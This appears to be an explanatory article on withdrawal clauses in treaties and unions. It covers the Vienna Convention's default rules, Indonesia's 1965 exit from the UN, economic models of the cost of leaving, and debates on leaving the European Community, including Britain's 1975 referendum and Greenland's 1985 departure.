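# Withdrawal clauses in unions and treaties, from Article 50 to NPT Article X

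## What is a withdrawal clause, and what if a treaty has none?

A withdrawal clause, or exit clause, is a treaty provision that lets a party end its own membership by a stated procedure. The United Kingdom left the European Union in 2020 under Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union. North Korea invoked Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, when it announced in 2003 that it was leaving. Withdrawal clauses usually appear near the end of a treaty, among the "final clauses" on signature, entry into force and amendment, and for a long time most lawyers considered them boilerplate.

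The general law on leaving a treaty comes from the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which has been in force since 1980 and has 119 parties. Article 2 defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title, so a "charter" or a "covenant" can be a treaty. A party is a state that has consented to a treaty and for which the treaty is in force. Withdrawal, also called denunciation, is the act by which one party ends its own membership. This ends a two-party treaty, but a treaty with many parties normally continues among those that stay.

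### Leaving a treaty and breaking it

Withdrawal differs from breach, though in both cases a state stops doing what it promised. Many states break treaties in secret, but a state can withdraw only by telling the other parties. Helfer's *Exiting Treaties* (2005) criticizes political scientists for treating both as "defection".

Breach and withdrawal also have different legal consequences. A state in breach keeps its seat and its vote, but it may have to answer before the treaty's tribunal, and the other parties may have a right to suspend their own obligations in response. A state that has followed the exit procedure owes no further performance once its notice period ends, so the other parties have no new breach to respond to. They can still put pressure on it outside the treaty and try to exclude it from the benefits of membership. The departing state also loses its delegates, its vote and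 its chance to place nationals on the treaty's monitoring bodies.

A state that simply stops performing a treaty without meeting the conditions in the withdrawal clause remains a party, and its conduct is a breach. Under Article 44 of the Vienna Convention, a state can withdraw only from the treaty as a whole, unless the treaty provides or the parties agree otherwise.

### The parts of a clause

Under most withdrawal clauses, a state can leave without giving a reason. It usually sends a letter of two or three paragraphs to the depositary, the government or official who keeps the treaty's papers (often the UN Secretary-General), giving the date it will cease to be a party. Arms-control treaties are the main exception. Many contain a supreme-interests clause, which allows a state to withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The state must name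 the events, but it also judges whether they qualify.

The clause also specifies who must receive the notice, whether the depositary, the other parties or an outside body such as the UN Security Council. It sets the notice period, the time between the announcement and the day the obligations end. The most common lengths are six and twelve months, according to Helfer (2012), in *Terminating Treaties*. The departing state must keep meeting its obligations during this period, and it remains responsible afterwards for any breach it committed before its exit took effect. This matters most when a state wants to leave in order to do something the treaty forbids, because the act stays prohibited until the notice period ends.

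Some treaties also bar states from giving notice of withdrawal for a set period after they join or after the treaty takes effect. Others allow withdrawal only at intervals. A typical convention of the International Labour Organization (ILO) allows denunciation, or withdrawal, during one year in every ten.

Any shared money or property has to be divided. When a member leaves the International Monetary Fund, for instance, the Fund stops normal transactions in that member's currency, and the two sides settle their accounts by agreement, or by a fallback schedule if they cannot agree promptly. Finally, a survival clause keeps some obligations in force for a time after the state has left. Investment treaties have the longest survival clauses. They commonly protect investments made before the end of the treaty for a further ten to twenty years, so a government can still be defending claims under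 the treaty a decade after leaving it.

Five real clauses give an idea of the range.

| Treaty and article | Grounds | Notice period | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Geneva Convention (1949), Article 63 | None | One year | A state at war stays in until peace, and until the release and return of protected people is complete |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972), Article XV | Extraordinary events that have jeopardised supreme interests, as the leaving state judges | Six months | The notice must describe the events |
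| UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982), Article 317 | None, though a state may give reasons | One year | Financial and contractual obligations from the time of membership survive |
| Mine Ban Convention (1997), Article 20 | Any, but with a full explanation | Six months | A state in armed conflict when the six months end stays in until the conflict is over |
| Paris Agreement (2015), Article 28 | None | One year | No notice in a party's first three years |

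The wartime rules in the Geneva Conventions and the mine-ban treaty keep a state bound during a war, when it would most want to leave. The missile treaty has no such rule, and its supreme-interests test instead lets a state leave when it feels most threatened.

### How common the clauses are, and how often states use them

Estimates of the share of treaties with an exit clause vary widely. A 2010 study by the political scientists Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau, which Helfer reports, took a random sample of 142 agreements from the UN's treaty series and found a clause in 60 per cent. Nearly all the human rights agreements had one, but fewer than half of the security agreements did. An older survey of treaties registered with the UN between 1967 and 1971 put the figure at nearly 90 per cent. The samples cover different years and different mixes of treaties, and the 2010 sample was mostly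 two-party agreements, so neither figure is strong evidence on its own. Many treaties also end after a fixed term unless the parties renew them, and negotiators may see less need for an exit clause in those.

Helfer used records from the UN, the ILO, the Council of Europe and other bodies to count withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004. He found 1,547 withdrawals and 32,021 ratifications, or about one withdrawal for every 21 ratifications. The withdrawals were concentrated in a few agreements, as states had left only 191 (3.5 per cent) of 5,416 post-war multilateral treaties. Older treaties had lost members more often. Of the 265 concluded in the first five years after the war, 37 had seen at least one withdrawal, which fits the idea that governments use withdrawal partly to leave outdated agreements. The number of withdrawals per year rose over the decades, but the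 number of treaty commitments also rose, and the withdrawal rate held steady or fell slightly.

From 1975 on, a state left a multilateral treaty about once every ten days, by Helfer's count. Most of these exits were less dramatic than that rate suggests. The count gives every departure the same weight and includes many routine ones, such as the denunciation of an old ILO convention that follows automatically when a state ratifies its replacement. It also leaves out notices that states later took back and departures from treaties that have no exit clause. Helfer had no way to record unwritten threats to leave, even when they won concessions from other parties.

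### The Vienna Convention's default rules

Under Article 42 of the Vienna Convention, a state may withdraw from a treaty only as the treaty or the convention allows. Article 54 lets a party withdraw under the treaty's own terms, or at any time if all the parties consent after consultation. With that consent, a state can leave any treaty, even one whose withdrawal clause would otherwise bind it for years.

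Article 56 covers treaties that have no provision on termination or withdrawal. By default, no state may withdraw from such a treaty. A state can overcome this presumption by establishing that the parties intended to allow withdrawal or by showing that the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. Even then, it must give at least twelve months' notice.

The wording is a vague compromise. The International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that prepared the convention, worked through reports by two British lawyers. Gerald Fitzmaurice proposed in 1957 to assume that a treaty without a withdrawal clause lasts indefinitely, with exceptions for types such as alliances and commercial treaties. Humphrey Waldock proposed in 1963 to list which treaties states could leave (trade agreements, alliances, arbitration treaties and the founding treaties of international organisations) and which they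 could not (boundary settlements, peace treaties and disarmament treaties). The drafters disagreed over the lists and settled on "the nature of the treaty", leaving later governments to argue about what that means.

States have disagreed about whether a party can leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause. In 1971 Senegal denounced two law-of-the-sea conventions that had none, arguing that they benefited rich fishing nations at the expense of poor ones, and the United Kingdom replied that it could not accept the denunciation as valid. UN bodies rejected North Korea's 1997 attempt to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Scholars still disagree about whether Article 56 of the Vienna Convention also states customary law, the unwritten law that binds states whether or not they have joined the convention. The Vienna Convention has no withdrawal clause either, so a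 state that wanted to leave it would have to make its case under Article 56.

An outright ban on withdrawal is much rarer than a missing clause. In *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*, Helfer (2019) knew of no international instrument that expressly prohibits withdrawal. The nearest example in his earlier work is the 1934 treaty on the Guantánamo Bay naval station, under which the lease continues until Cuba and the United States agree to change it or the United States abandons the base.

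Two further articles let parties out of a treaty when certain events occur. Article 60 covers material breach, which means repudiating the treaty in a way the convention does not permit or violating a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. In a two-party treaty, a material breach by one side entitles the other to terminate or suspend the treaty. If the treaty has more parties, the others may terminate it or expel the offender only by unanimous agreement. A party specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. Any other party may suspend its own performance only if the breach radically changes every party's position under the treaty, as might happen when one member of a disarmament agreement starts to rearm. These rules do not apply to provisions that protect people under humanitarian treaties, so parties must still observe those provisions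 after another party violates them.

Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a state to withdraw because of a fundamental change of circumstances, but the drafters made it hard to use. The parties must not have foreseen the change. The old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations still to be performed. A state cannot use Article 62 to leave a boundary treaty, or where the change results from its own breach. It must also notify the other parties, give its reasons and, except in special urgency, wait at least three months for objections. If a party objects, they must seek a peaceful settlement, and if they haven't reached one after twelve months, either side may start a conciliation procedure. A government that could use an ordinary withdrawal clause would have little reason to rely on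 Article 62.

Under Article 68 of the convention, a state that has given notice may revoke it at any time before it takes effect. The Gambia and South Africa both did so after announcing that they would leave the International Criminal Court, so a notice period can give a state time to reconsider as well as warn others. Under Article 70, a state that leaves no longer has to perform the treaty, but its departure does not affect any right, obligation or legal situation that arose while it was a party. It still owes its debts and remains responsible for past violations. Article 43 adds that a state keeps any duty that international law imposes on it independently of the treaty, so a country that left every treaty against torture would still be forbidden to torture.

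### The United Nations and the missing clause

The UN Charter is the most prominent treaty without a withdrawal clause. Article 1 of the Covenant of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor founded after the First World War, let any member leave on two years' notice, provided that it had fulfilled its international obligations by then. Japan and Germany gave notice in 1933 and Italy in 1937, and by leaving they escaped even the mild sanctions the League had tried to impose. Helfer counts these departures among the reasons the Charter has no withdrawal clause.

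The delegates who finished the UN Charter at San Francisco in 1945 discussed withdrawal at length. They recorded an understanding, outside the text, that a member might leave if exceptional circumstances compelled it to, or if the organisation had clearly failed in its purposes.

Indonesia tested this in January 1965. President Sukarno's stated reason was Malaysia's election to the Security Council, though the New Zealand newspaper The Press, in *Protest At U.N. As Indonesia Rejoins* (1966), called this the ostensible reason. In a letter that the United Nations (1965) circulated, the Indonesian government announced that it had decided to withdraw "at this stage and under the present circumstances", and to leave the UN's food, children's and education agencies too. It gave no notice period, and according to the letter the withdrawal had already taken place on 1 January.

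The Secretary-General took five weeks to reply. In *Letter Dated 26 February 1965 from the Secretary-General*, Thant (1965) observed that the Charter had "no express provision" for the situation and recalled the San Francisco declaration. He noted Indonesia's decision without accepting or disputing its legality, and hoped the country would in due time resume full co-operation.

Indonesia returned after Sukarno had lost power. The United Nations' note *Indonesia* records a telegram of 19 September 1966 announcing the decision "to resume full cooperation", and nine days later the President of the General Assembly invited the Indonesian delegates to take their seats. A state that had left would have needed to be admitted again, which required a recommendation from the Security Council and so risked a veto. The Assembly avoided this by treating the absence as a pause in cooperation, although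 many members had regarded it as a withdrawal when it happened. Indonesia accepted the new description.

The same thing had happened in the 1950s, when the Soviet Union and eight allies walked out of the World Health Organization, and Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland walked out of UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency. Neither organisation's founding treaty had an exit clause, and all the states came back within some years. Helfer notes that such returning members paid part of the dues for the time they had been away. Some scholars take the pattern as proof that customary law forbids leaving a treaty that has no withdrawal clause. The pattern shows at least that governments later found it convenient to talk as if this were so. The missing clause did not stop any of these states from walking out, but it left them without an agreed procedure. Indonesia, for example, had no agreed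 notice period to observe, and nobody could be sure whether it was still a member. After the UNESCO walkouts, the United States proposed an amendment to the organisation's constitution to authorise withdrawal, and the members adopted it.

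## Why would states put an exit in a promise they want kept?

Unlike UNESCO's members, most negotiators have to decide on an exit clause before anyone knows how the treaty will turn out. Each government would prefer to be the only one able to leave. Since a withdrawal clause normally gives every party the same right, negotiators have to weigh their own freedom to leave against being less able to rely on the others to stay.

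### Exit as insurance

A government that joins a treaty can't know how burdensome compliance will be in ten years. An industry may collapse, or a tribunal may read the text in a way nobody at the negotiations expected. Helfer compares an exit clause to an insurance policy against such surprises. A state that can leave a bad deal risks less by entering it. He therefore expects more states to ratify a treaty that has an exit, and to accept obligations that require larger changes in what they do.

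The insurance also matters once the treaty is in force, because a treaty can turn out to require more than governments can or will deliver. Helfer argues in *Flexibility in International Agreements* that states with no lawful way to adjust will then tend to violate it. An exit clause lets them leave lawfully instead, though the other members may not always prefer that to keeping a member who breaks the rules.

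Economists make a related argument under the name of efficient breach. Sometimes one party loses more by performing a contract than all the others gain from it. In theory, that party could pay the others enough to release it and still come out ahead. Huysmans and Crombez (2016), in *I am leaving EU*, apply the idea to federations and currency unions. They doubt that governments could agree on such a payment in the middle of a break-up, so they see a case for fixing the terms of departure in advance.

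This insurance has drawbacks, some of which fall on the other members. Helfer expects states to use an easy exit, or threaten to, whenever compliance becomes inconvenient. Partners who foresee this will commit less to the agreement. For instance, a country that expects its neighbour to abandon a shared electricity grid will keep its old power stations running, and the grid will save both countries less money than it could have.

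### The case for leaving the exit out

In *Optimal secession rules*, the economists Bordignon and Brusco model this loss of confidence. Two identical members form a federation that lasts two periods. In the first period, they may receive a benefit that depends on how stable they expect the federation to be. A common currency, for example, attracts more foreign investment if investors believe it will survive. In the second period, after conditions have changed for better or worse, each member either accepts the federation's division of resources or starts a secession war.

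If the federation breaks up, agreed rules for leaving are better than a war. But the rules may also make a break-up more likely, which hurts members even before any break-up because outsiders and partners have less faith in the union. Bordignon and Brusco conclude that a constitution may do better without secession rules if the benefit from perceived stability is large enough. Without such rules, leaving is harder, so members are less likely to do it.

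Refusing an exit can also signal commitment. Huysmans (2018), in *Heterogeneity, Vetoes, and Exit Clauses in Federal Systems*, summarises earlier work on contracts by Kathryn Spier and Helmut Rainer, in which parties give up exit terms for this reason. The signal is informative because someone who expects to leave has more to lose by giving up the exit. A bride or groom who asks for generous divorce terms before the wedding, for example, may raise doubts about their commitment. But a government with no plan to leave may still want an exit as a precaution, so a treaty without one will keep out some cautious states along with the insincere ones.

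The American constitutional lawyer Cass Sunstein argued in 1991 that a federation's constitution should contain no right to secede. On Huysmans and Crombez's account, he sees a constitution as a way for members to commit in advance to the better of several possible futures. Chen and Ordeshook (1994), in *Constitutional Secession Clauses*, model this idea as a game with three members, one of them disadvantaged. The game has two stable outcomes. In one, the disadvantaged member leaves and the others let it go. In the other, it stays because the others would punish it for leaving. Each outcome holds as long as everyone expects it. A constitution's wording on secession can therefore matter even when no court could enforce it, because the wording gives members a shared expectation to act on.

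Huysmans and Crombez object that this argument rests on strong assumptions. Chen and Ordeshook assume that keeping the federation together is always best for the members as a whole. They also assume that an exit clause would make leaving costless and that nobody can leave without one, though Bangladesh left Pakistan in 1971 through a war, with no exit clause. In Huysmans and Crombez's own model, a member can always attempt a costly unilateral exit, and under that condition a suitably costly exit clause does not make departure more likely.

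That result depends on how bad it is to leave without an exit clause. A region that secedes without permission may face an army, whereas a state that walks out of a treaty usually faces protests and a legal dispute. Omitting the clause therefore deters departure much less in a treaty than in a federation. This weakens Bordignon and Brusco's argument for silence when it is applied to treaties, since the argument depends on the missing clause being a real obstacle.

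### Threats to leave

Sunstein's other objection was that a member with a right to secede can blackmail the rest by threatening to leave whenever it wants a concession. Suppose one province produces most of a federation's oil. Its leaders could threaten to secede at every budget, and the other provinces would have to guess whether they meant it. Huysmans notes that the danger is greatest when members lack information about one another, because a bluff is then hard to recognise.

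The same threat can also protect a member from mistreatment. *Federalism, political imbalance, and the right to secession* argues that an easy exit can sometimes stabilise a federation. When one group of members has lasting political dominance, the weaker ones have little reason to trust it to keep the original bargain. If they can leave easily, the dominant group risks losing them by abusing its position. Huysmans draws on similar reasoning and expects demand for an exit to be strongest among members whose interests differ most from the majority's.

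A member that threatens to leave is blackmailing the others if it wants a larger share than it originally agreed to, but defending itself if it wants them to honour what they agreed. In practice both sides usually claim to be defending the original deal, and a right to leave strengthens a member's complaint equally whether or not it is honest.

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of how leaving and complaining interact in *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970). When an organisation gets worse, its members or customers can leave (exit) or stay and press for improvement (voice). Loyalty is an attachment that keeps people from leaving as soon as they find something better.

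The option to leave strengthens a member's complaint if the other members believe the threat and would suffer from the departure. It also helps if the member would rather stay, because then there is something to bargain over. But if leaving is too easy, dissatisfied members don't bother to argue. One of Hirschman's examples was the Nigerian railway, which performed badly even though it had to compete with lorries. The customers with most reason to complain moved their goods to the road, and public money covered the railway's losses, so its managers felt little pressure from complaints or lost revenue. Loyalty can help in such a case by keeping the most critical customers long enough for their complaints to have some effect.

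Some threats to leave treaties have worked. The United States once gave notice that it would leave the Warsaw Convention, which governs airlines' liability for accidents. The notice forced a change in the liability rules, and the United States withdrew it before it took effect. The United States also left the ILO and UNESCO in the 1970s and 1980s, depriving them of money and support, and rejoined after they had changed in ways it wanted. Helfer observes that powerful states are likely to gain more from this tactic than weak ones, because others feel their absence more. A small country may need to find allies before anyone takes its threat seriously.

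Members can also lose a critic to a rival organisation. Iceland left the international whaling convention in 1992 and set up a separate body for the North Atlantic with other pro-whaling states. Until it rejoined in 2002, it had no vote in the commission whose policy it opposed.

In a 1984 experiment that Helfer describes, John Orbell and colleagues had people play a prisoners' dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by cheating but all earn more if everyone cooperates. They then offered the players a fixed payment to leave. More cheats than cooperators took it, although the researchers had expected the reverse because cooperators earn less. The researchers attributed this to the cooperators' concern for the group. That concern looks much like Hirschman's loyalty, although governments may not behave like laboratory volunteers.

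### Setting the price of exit

If an exit can be too easy or too hard, negotiators might aim for something in between. The Latin Monetary Union, a currency union that Belgium, France, Italy and Switzerland formed in 1865, attached a financial cost to leaving. An 1885 clause required a departing state to buy back its silver from the other members' banks, at a time when silver had lost much of its value against gold. No member left until Switzerland did in 1926. Huysmans and Crombez suggest that the clause may have helped to hold the union together, though a single case can't show that it did.

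In an example with invented numbers, membership of a treaty is worth +10 to a state in normal times (probability 0.8) and −50 in bad times (probability 0.2). With no exit, the expected value of joining is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2, so the state stays out.

Now suppose the state can leave, but loses *c* by doing so. In bad times it will leave to avoid the loss of 50, as long as *c* is less than 50. If it stays in normal times, joining is worth 8 − 0.2*c*, which is zero or more when *c* is no higher than 40.

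The state may also be tempted to leave in normal times. Suppose staying then brings it 10, while leaving brings it 25 minus the cost of exit, *c*. It stays only if *c* is at least 15, so a workable cost lies between 15 and 40.

| Cost of leaving | Normal times | Bad times | Expected value of joining | What the state does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Leaves, +20 | Leaves, −5 | +15 | Joins, but never stays |
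| 25 | Stays, +10 | Leaves, −25 | +3 | Joins, and leaves only in bad times |
| 45 | Stays, +10 | Leaves, −45 | −1 | Does not join |
| No exit allowed | Stays, +10 | Stays, −50 | −2 | Does not join |

The state behaves the same way at any exit cost between 15 and 40, so the exact figure only affects who bears the loss. If the cost is a payment to the other members, they will want it near 40. If it benefits nobody, as with a long dispute, everyone should prefer 15.

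If the gain from quitting rises to 60, no single cost of leaving will both make joining worthwhile and keep the state in during normal times. It would stay in normal times only if leaving cost at least 50, but at that level membership is again worth −2, so it would not join. At a lower cost, such as 40, it could join intending to leave whatever happened and expect to come out 8 ahead.

An exit penalty that varied with circumstances would solve this. If the penalty were 50 in normal times and 40 in bad ones, the state would be just willing to join and, in normal times, just willing to stay. Huysmans and Crombez likewise find that penalties tied to circumstances can let a union dissolve when its members would do better apart. However, someone has to establish that times are bad, and under a supreme-interests clause that is the state that wants to leave.

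### Repeated dealings, reputation and the states that stay

The illustration assumes that membership has a single outcome. Most treaties run for years, and three quiet years at 10 each are worth more than a one-off gain of 25. A patient government therefore has less reason to quit than in the illustration.

Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, model a trade agreement with an escape clause, which lets a state suspend an obligation for a time without leaving the treaty. Two countries first agree on a penalty for using the clause, then set their trade barriers period after period. In any period, a government may come under unexpected pressure to protect its own firms. It keeps to the agreement unless the gain from raising barriers exceeds the penalty, in which case it raises them, pays the penalty openly and goes back to cooperating. The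 other country tolerates this because it may need the same relief later. The government pays without being forced to, because raising barriers without paying would end the other country's cooperation for good.

If the penalty is very low, governments use the clause constantly and the agreement achieves little. The penalty also has an upper limit, at which a government would be equally willing to accept the penalty and return to the agreement or to leave for good. Above that limit, a bad enough shock ends the agreement, and such a shock is practically certain to come eventually. The limit is lower for governments that care less about the future. Rosendorff and Milner show that, with politics this uncertain, the right escape clause leaves both countries at least as well off as without one. They add that it should make the initial agreement easier to reach. Governments bargain harder over terms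 that will bind them for decades, and an escape clause makes those terms less final.

The evidence comes from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main world trade treaty before 1995. A state that used its general escape clause, Article XIX, had to compensate the affected exporters or accept retaliation. States used it 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They used anti-dumping duties, which carried no such obligation, more than two thousand times from 1970 on. The pattern fits the theory, but the two measures also differ in other ways. For example, an anti-dumping complaint accuses foreign firms of selling at unfairly low prices, which may make the duties easier to defend at home.

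Escape clauses are rare in arms control. Rosendorff and Milner suggest this is because leaders face fewer sudden demands from domestic interest groups in this area. A simpler reason may be that a tariff can be lowered again after a year, while a state that suspends a weapons limit may still have the new weapons when the suspension ends. Arms-control negotiators who want flexibility have therefore mostly relied on withdrawal, after which a state does not automatically return to the treaty.

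Outside trade, few treaties can impose a financial penalty on a state that leaves. Such a state mainly loses the treaty's benefits and some of its reputation, and drafters can't set the size of either loss. Helfer conjectures that a state which rarely leaves treaties will suffer about as little from one departure as it would have from declining to join, but that a state which leaves one treaty after another will look much like one that breaks them. A state that quits after collecting the benefits but before doing its own part can also expect others to treat its exit like a breach.

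A good explanation can make withdrawal less damaging for the state that leaves. In 2005 the United States left a protocol that let the International Court of Justice hear disputes about consular rights, after several cases about foreign prisoners on American death rows. A State Department official said the court's interpretation had been unexpected, and promised that the country would obey the existing judgments and remain in the underlying consular convention.

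The illustration also counts only the gains and losses of the state that leaves. The harm to the remaining members depends heavily on whether they can exclude that state from the benefits. A country that quits a free-trade agreement loses access to the other members' markets, so negotiators can offer an easy exit with little risk that anyone will take it. A country that quits a climate agreement still benefits from the others' emission cuts. Its gain from leaving may be large, as in the version of the illustration where no cost works, and its departure may lead others to stop cutting emissions too.

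The legal scholar John Setear, writing about protecting the ozone layer, thought an outright ban on exit was probably best for treaties of this second kind. Helfer answers that this makes sense only once every state that matters has joined. Before then, a ban may keep cautious states away. The five countries around the Caspian Sea avoided this problem when they negotiated a convention on its pollution in 2003. They agreed that it would take effect only when all five had ratified it, and removed the withdrawal clause from the draft. Negotiators who need nearly two hundred states can't easily do the same, because a single government could then stop the treaty from taking effect.

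## Could a country leave the European Community before 2009?

The six states that founded the European Economic Community in 1957 also left out a withdrawal clause. They concluded the treaty for an unlimited period, and no such clause existed until the Lisbon Treaty took effect in December 2009. Lawyers argued for decades over whether a member could lawfully leave without one, but the Court of Justice, the Community's own court, never had to decide.

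The treaties' silence on withdrawal was probably deliberate. Athanassiou (2009), in the European Central Bank working paper *Withdrawal and Expulsion from the EU and EMU*, reports three explanations. An exit clause might have cast doubt on the members' commitment, and it might have made departures more likely. The drafters would also have had to work out the procedure for leaving and its consequences, a daunting task when the common market did not yet exist.

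Some of the founders spoke as if no member could leave. Jean Monnet chaired the negotiations for the Community's forerunner, the European Coal and Steel Community of 1951. *Article 50 TEU* (Wieduwilt, 2015) quotes a press release in which Monnet compared the new body to a federation, from which "no State can secede by its own unilateral decision", and said that its members were committing themselves without limit in time. Yet the coal and steel treaty had a fixed term of fifty years and expired in 2002, so Monnet's words are better evidence of what he hoped for than of what the governments had signed.

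### The argument that members could not leave alone

Opponents of a right to leave argued that the same six governments had set an end date for their 1951 treaty but concluded the 1957 treaty for an unlimited period, so they presumably meant the second commitment to last. According to Athanassiou, Joseph Weiler, a scholar of European law who wrote on the question in 1985, even treated the provisions on unlimited duration as "non-withdrawal clauses". The 1957 treaty's preamble also referred to an "ever closer union" among Europe's peoples, and the members renewed that aim each time they revised the treaties.

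A second argument against unilateral withdrawal was that it would change the treaties without the required consent. A member's departure required amendments, for instance to the list of parties and the territory to which the treaties applied, and every member had to agree to them.

The treaties gave an aggrieved member other remedies. It could take another member to the Court of Justice, or ask the Court to annul an act that a Community institution had no power to adopt. It could also take certain emergency measures in wartime or serious unrest. Athanassiou infers that the drafters never meant withdrawal to serve as a remedy. He leaves room for a narrow exception when a state faces an extremely serious and lasting breach, or an extraordinary crisis, and all these procedures have failed.

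Opponents of a right to leave could also quote the Court of Justice. Flaminio Costa, an Italian shareholder in an electricity company that Italy had nationalised in 1962, argued in a dispute over an electricity bill that the nationalisation law infringed the Community treaty. In *Costa v ENEL*, the Court of Justice (1964) held that a national law could not override an earlier commitment to the Community. It reasoned that by creating a Community "of unlimited duration" with real powers of its own, the members had accepted "a permanent limitation of their sovereign rights". *Flaminio Costa v ENEL (Procedure)* reproduces more of the sentence, which adds that no later unilateral act incompatible with the Community could prevail against this limitation.

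Italy was not trying to leave the Community when the Court wrote that sentence. The Court was explaining why a state that remained a member could not choose which Community rules to obey, which does not necessarily mean that a state could not leave. Still, the sentence seems to rule out unilateral withdrawal when read by itself, and the Court's view of the Community suggests that a government claiming a right to leave would have had difficulty persuading it.

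### The argument that they could

Supporters of a right to leave started from the fact that sovereign states had created the Community. Athanassiou cites the German lawyer Zeh for the view that such states may always withdraw from their international commitments. *Leaving the European Union, the Union way* (Hillion, 2016) sets out a more cautious argument. The Court of Justice accepted that the treaties were an international agreement even when it described them as a constitution, so the general law of treaties would supply a rule on leaving if they contained none.

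Treaty law gave little help to a state that wanted to leave. Athanassiou found a consensus among commentators that nothing in the Community treaties overcame the Vienna Convention's presumption against withdrawal. In 1982, the American writer John Hill contrasted the Community treaty with a military alliance, which a party can normally leave on reasonable notice.

Supporters could instead invoke the rule on a fundamental change of circumstances, but its conditions were strict. Hill doubted that it fitted a treaty whose members could adapt it to new conditions. Perakis (2019), in *Exiting the European Union*, adds that governments had long been able to veto decisions that threatened their vital interests, so they could hardly say that changes in the Community had surprised them. The German jurist Karl Doehring was more sympathetic to a state if the common institutions had exceeded their powers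 and left it no other way out, but he was describing an emergency, not an ordinary policy dispute.

Words such as "unlimited" did not settle the matter either. A contract of employment with no end date is also unlimited, and either side can usually end it. Hillion points out that England and Scotland agreed in 1706 to unite "forever after", yet lawyers regard their union as reversible. He also cites the Canadian Supreme Court, which held in 1998 that a province might secede even though the constitution provided no right to do so. But the court required negotiations with the rest of the country, so its ruling supports an agreed exit better than a unilateral one.

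The two camps largely agreed about exits by consent. Athanassiou, Perakis and Wieduwilt all accept that a member could have left before 2009 through a treaty amendment if every other member had consented. The camps disagreed about whether a state could leave if its partners refused, or would agree only on terms it could not accept.

### Britain's vote in 1975

Britain held a referendum on whether to stay in the European Community less than two and a half years after joining. It had joined in January 1973 under a Conservative government. Labour won office the following year, renegotiated parts of the terms of entry between April 1974 and March 1975, and held the referendum that June. About two-thirds of voters chose to stay.

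Hillion takes the ballot question as a sign that nobody in Britain doubted that the country could leave. According to Perakis, no other member or Community institution contested Britain's right to leave before the vote. Athanassiou goes further and writes that holding the vote presupposed a right of withdrawal.

Britain's 1975 referendum on membership is the best evidence from practice for a right to leave, but it is fairly weak. The other governments raised no legal objection, perhaps because they wanted Britain to stay and a protest during the campaign could have helped the leave side. Their silence was also compatible with an exit by agreement, through a treaty amendment negotiated after a vote to leave. Since Britain voted to stay, they never had to say whether it could have left without their agreement. Huysmans likewise concludes that the referendum did not establish a permanent right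 to leave for all members.

In 1981 Britain's opposition Labour Party planned to take the country out of the Community without another referendum, relying on international law. Greece's socialist opposition party, PASOK, had similar intentions. Labour lost the 1983 election, and PASOK kept Greece in after winning power in autumn 1981.

### The German court and the "masters of the treaties"

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court came closer to the question in October 1993, when it ruled on complaints against the Maastricht Treaty, which created the European Union. According to its press office's *Judgment of 12 October 1993* (1993), the court admitted only one of the five complaints for review. The issue was whether transferring powers to Europe would make the right to vote in German parliamentary elections meaningless. The court let ratification go ahead, reasoning that the Union was an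 association of sovereign states with defined powers and that national parliaments still provided most of its democratic legitimacy.

In its reasoning, the court described the members as "masters of treaties". They had joined for an indefinite period but could ultimately revoke their membership by a "contrary act", according to the English summary in German History in Documents and Images' *Constitutional Reservations against Maastricht Dismissed* (1993). Athanassiou and Perakis both read this as supporting a state's right to leave by its own decision.

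The German lawyer Georg Ress thought this reading was a mistake, and a common one in Germany. His note on the judgment, *Decision concerning the Maastricht Treaty of October 12, 1993* (Ress, 1994), stresses that the court spoke of the "masters" in the plural. On his reading, the passage meant that the states that had made the treaty together could also undo it together. Hardly anyone disputed that they had this collective control.

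The wording allows both readings. The broader reading fits the rest of the court's argument, because a state that needs its partners' permission to leave is less obviously sovereign. But a national court can decide only what its own constitution permits. Even if the judges meant that Germany could leave unilaterally, France and the Netherlands would not have had to accept that its exit was lawful.

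Hill had already suggested that the legal answer might not matter much in practice, since the Community had no sanction that could hold a determined state. He was right that nobody could have forced such a state to stay, but the law would still have affected most of what followed, including whether courts elsewhere kept applying Community law to the country's firms and citizens, and whether the country owed compensation for breaking the treaty.

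### How Greenland left

The members negotiated only one departure, that of Greenland, an island with about 50,000 people. Greenland had been a Danish colony until 1953, when it became an ordinary part of Denmark, so it had no separate choice when Denmark voted on joining the Community in October 1972. About 70 per cent of Greenland's voters were against joining, but the Danish majority was in favour, and Greenland entered with Denmark in January 1973. The Faroe Islands, which already had home rule, stayed out.

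Greenland's main grievance was over fishing, because it lived largely from its fisheries and membership gave the Community a say over who could fish in its waters and how much they could catch. Foreign trawlers, many of them West German, competed with Greenlandic boats for the same stocks. Membership also strengthened the demand for self-government. Denmark granted home rule in 1979, and the new government in Nuuk called a referendum on Community membership for 23 February 1982. Voters chose to leave by roughly 53 per cent to 47, a much narrower margin than in 1972. Supporters of membership had pointed to the Community's development money and its market for Greenland's fish.

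The vote alone could not take Greenland out of the Community, because home rule did not cover foreign affairs and Greenland was not a party to the treaties. *The Withdrawal Clause of the Lisbon Treaty* points out that Denmark, not Greenland, asked the other members to change how the treaties applied to the island. These countries were sensitive to Greenland's wishes because of its colonial past, but several wanted to keep fishing there, and each had a veto.

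The talks took about two years. On 13 March 1984 the ten members signed a treaty that made Greenland one of the overseas countries and territories, a category the Community had first created for its members' colonies. These territories were associated with the Community but not part of it, and most Community law did not apply to them. Greenland kept duty-free access to the Community market for its fish, provided that Community boats had satisfactory access to its waters. Under a separate fisheries agreement, the Community paid for that access, at first about 26.5 million European currency units (the forerunner of the euro) a year.

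All ten members had to ratify the 1984 treaty. They had hoped it would take effect on 1 January 1985, but the last ratification came too late, and Greenland left on 1 February, almost three years after its referendum.

### What Greenland proved

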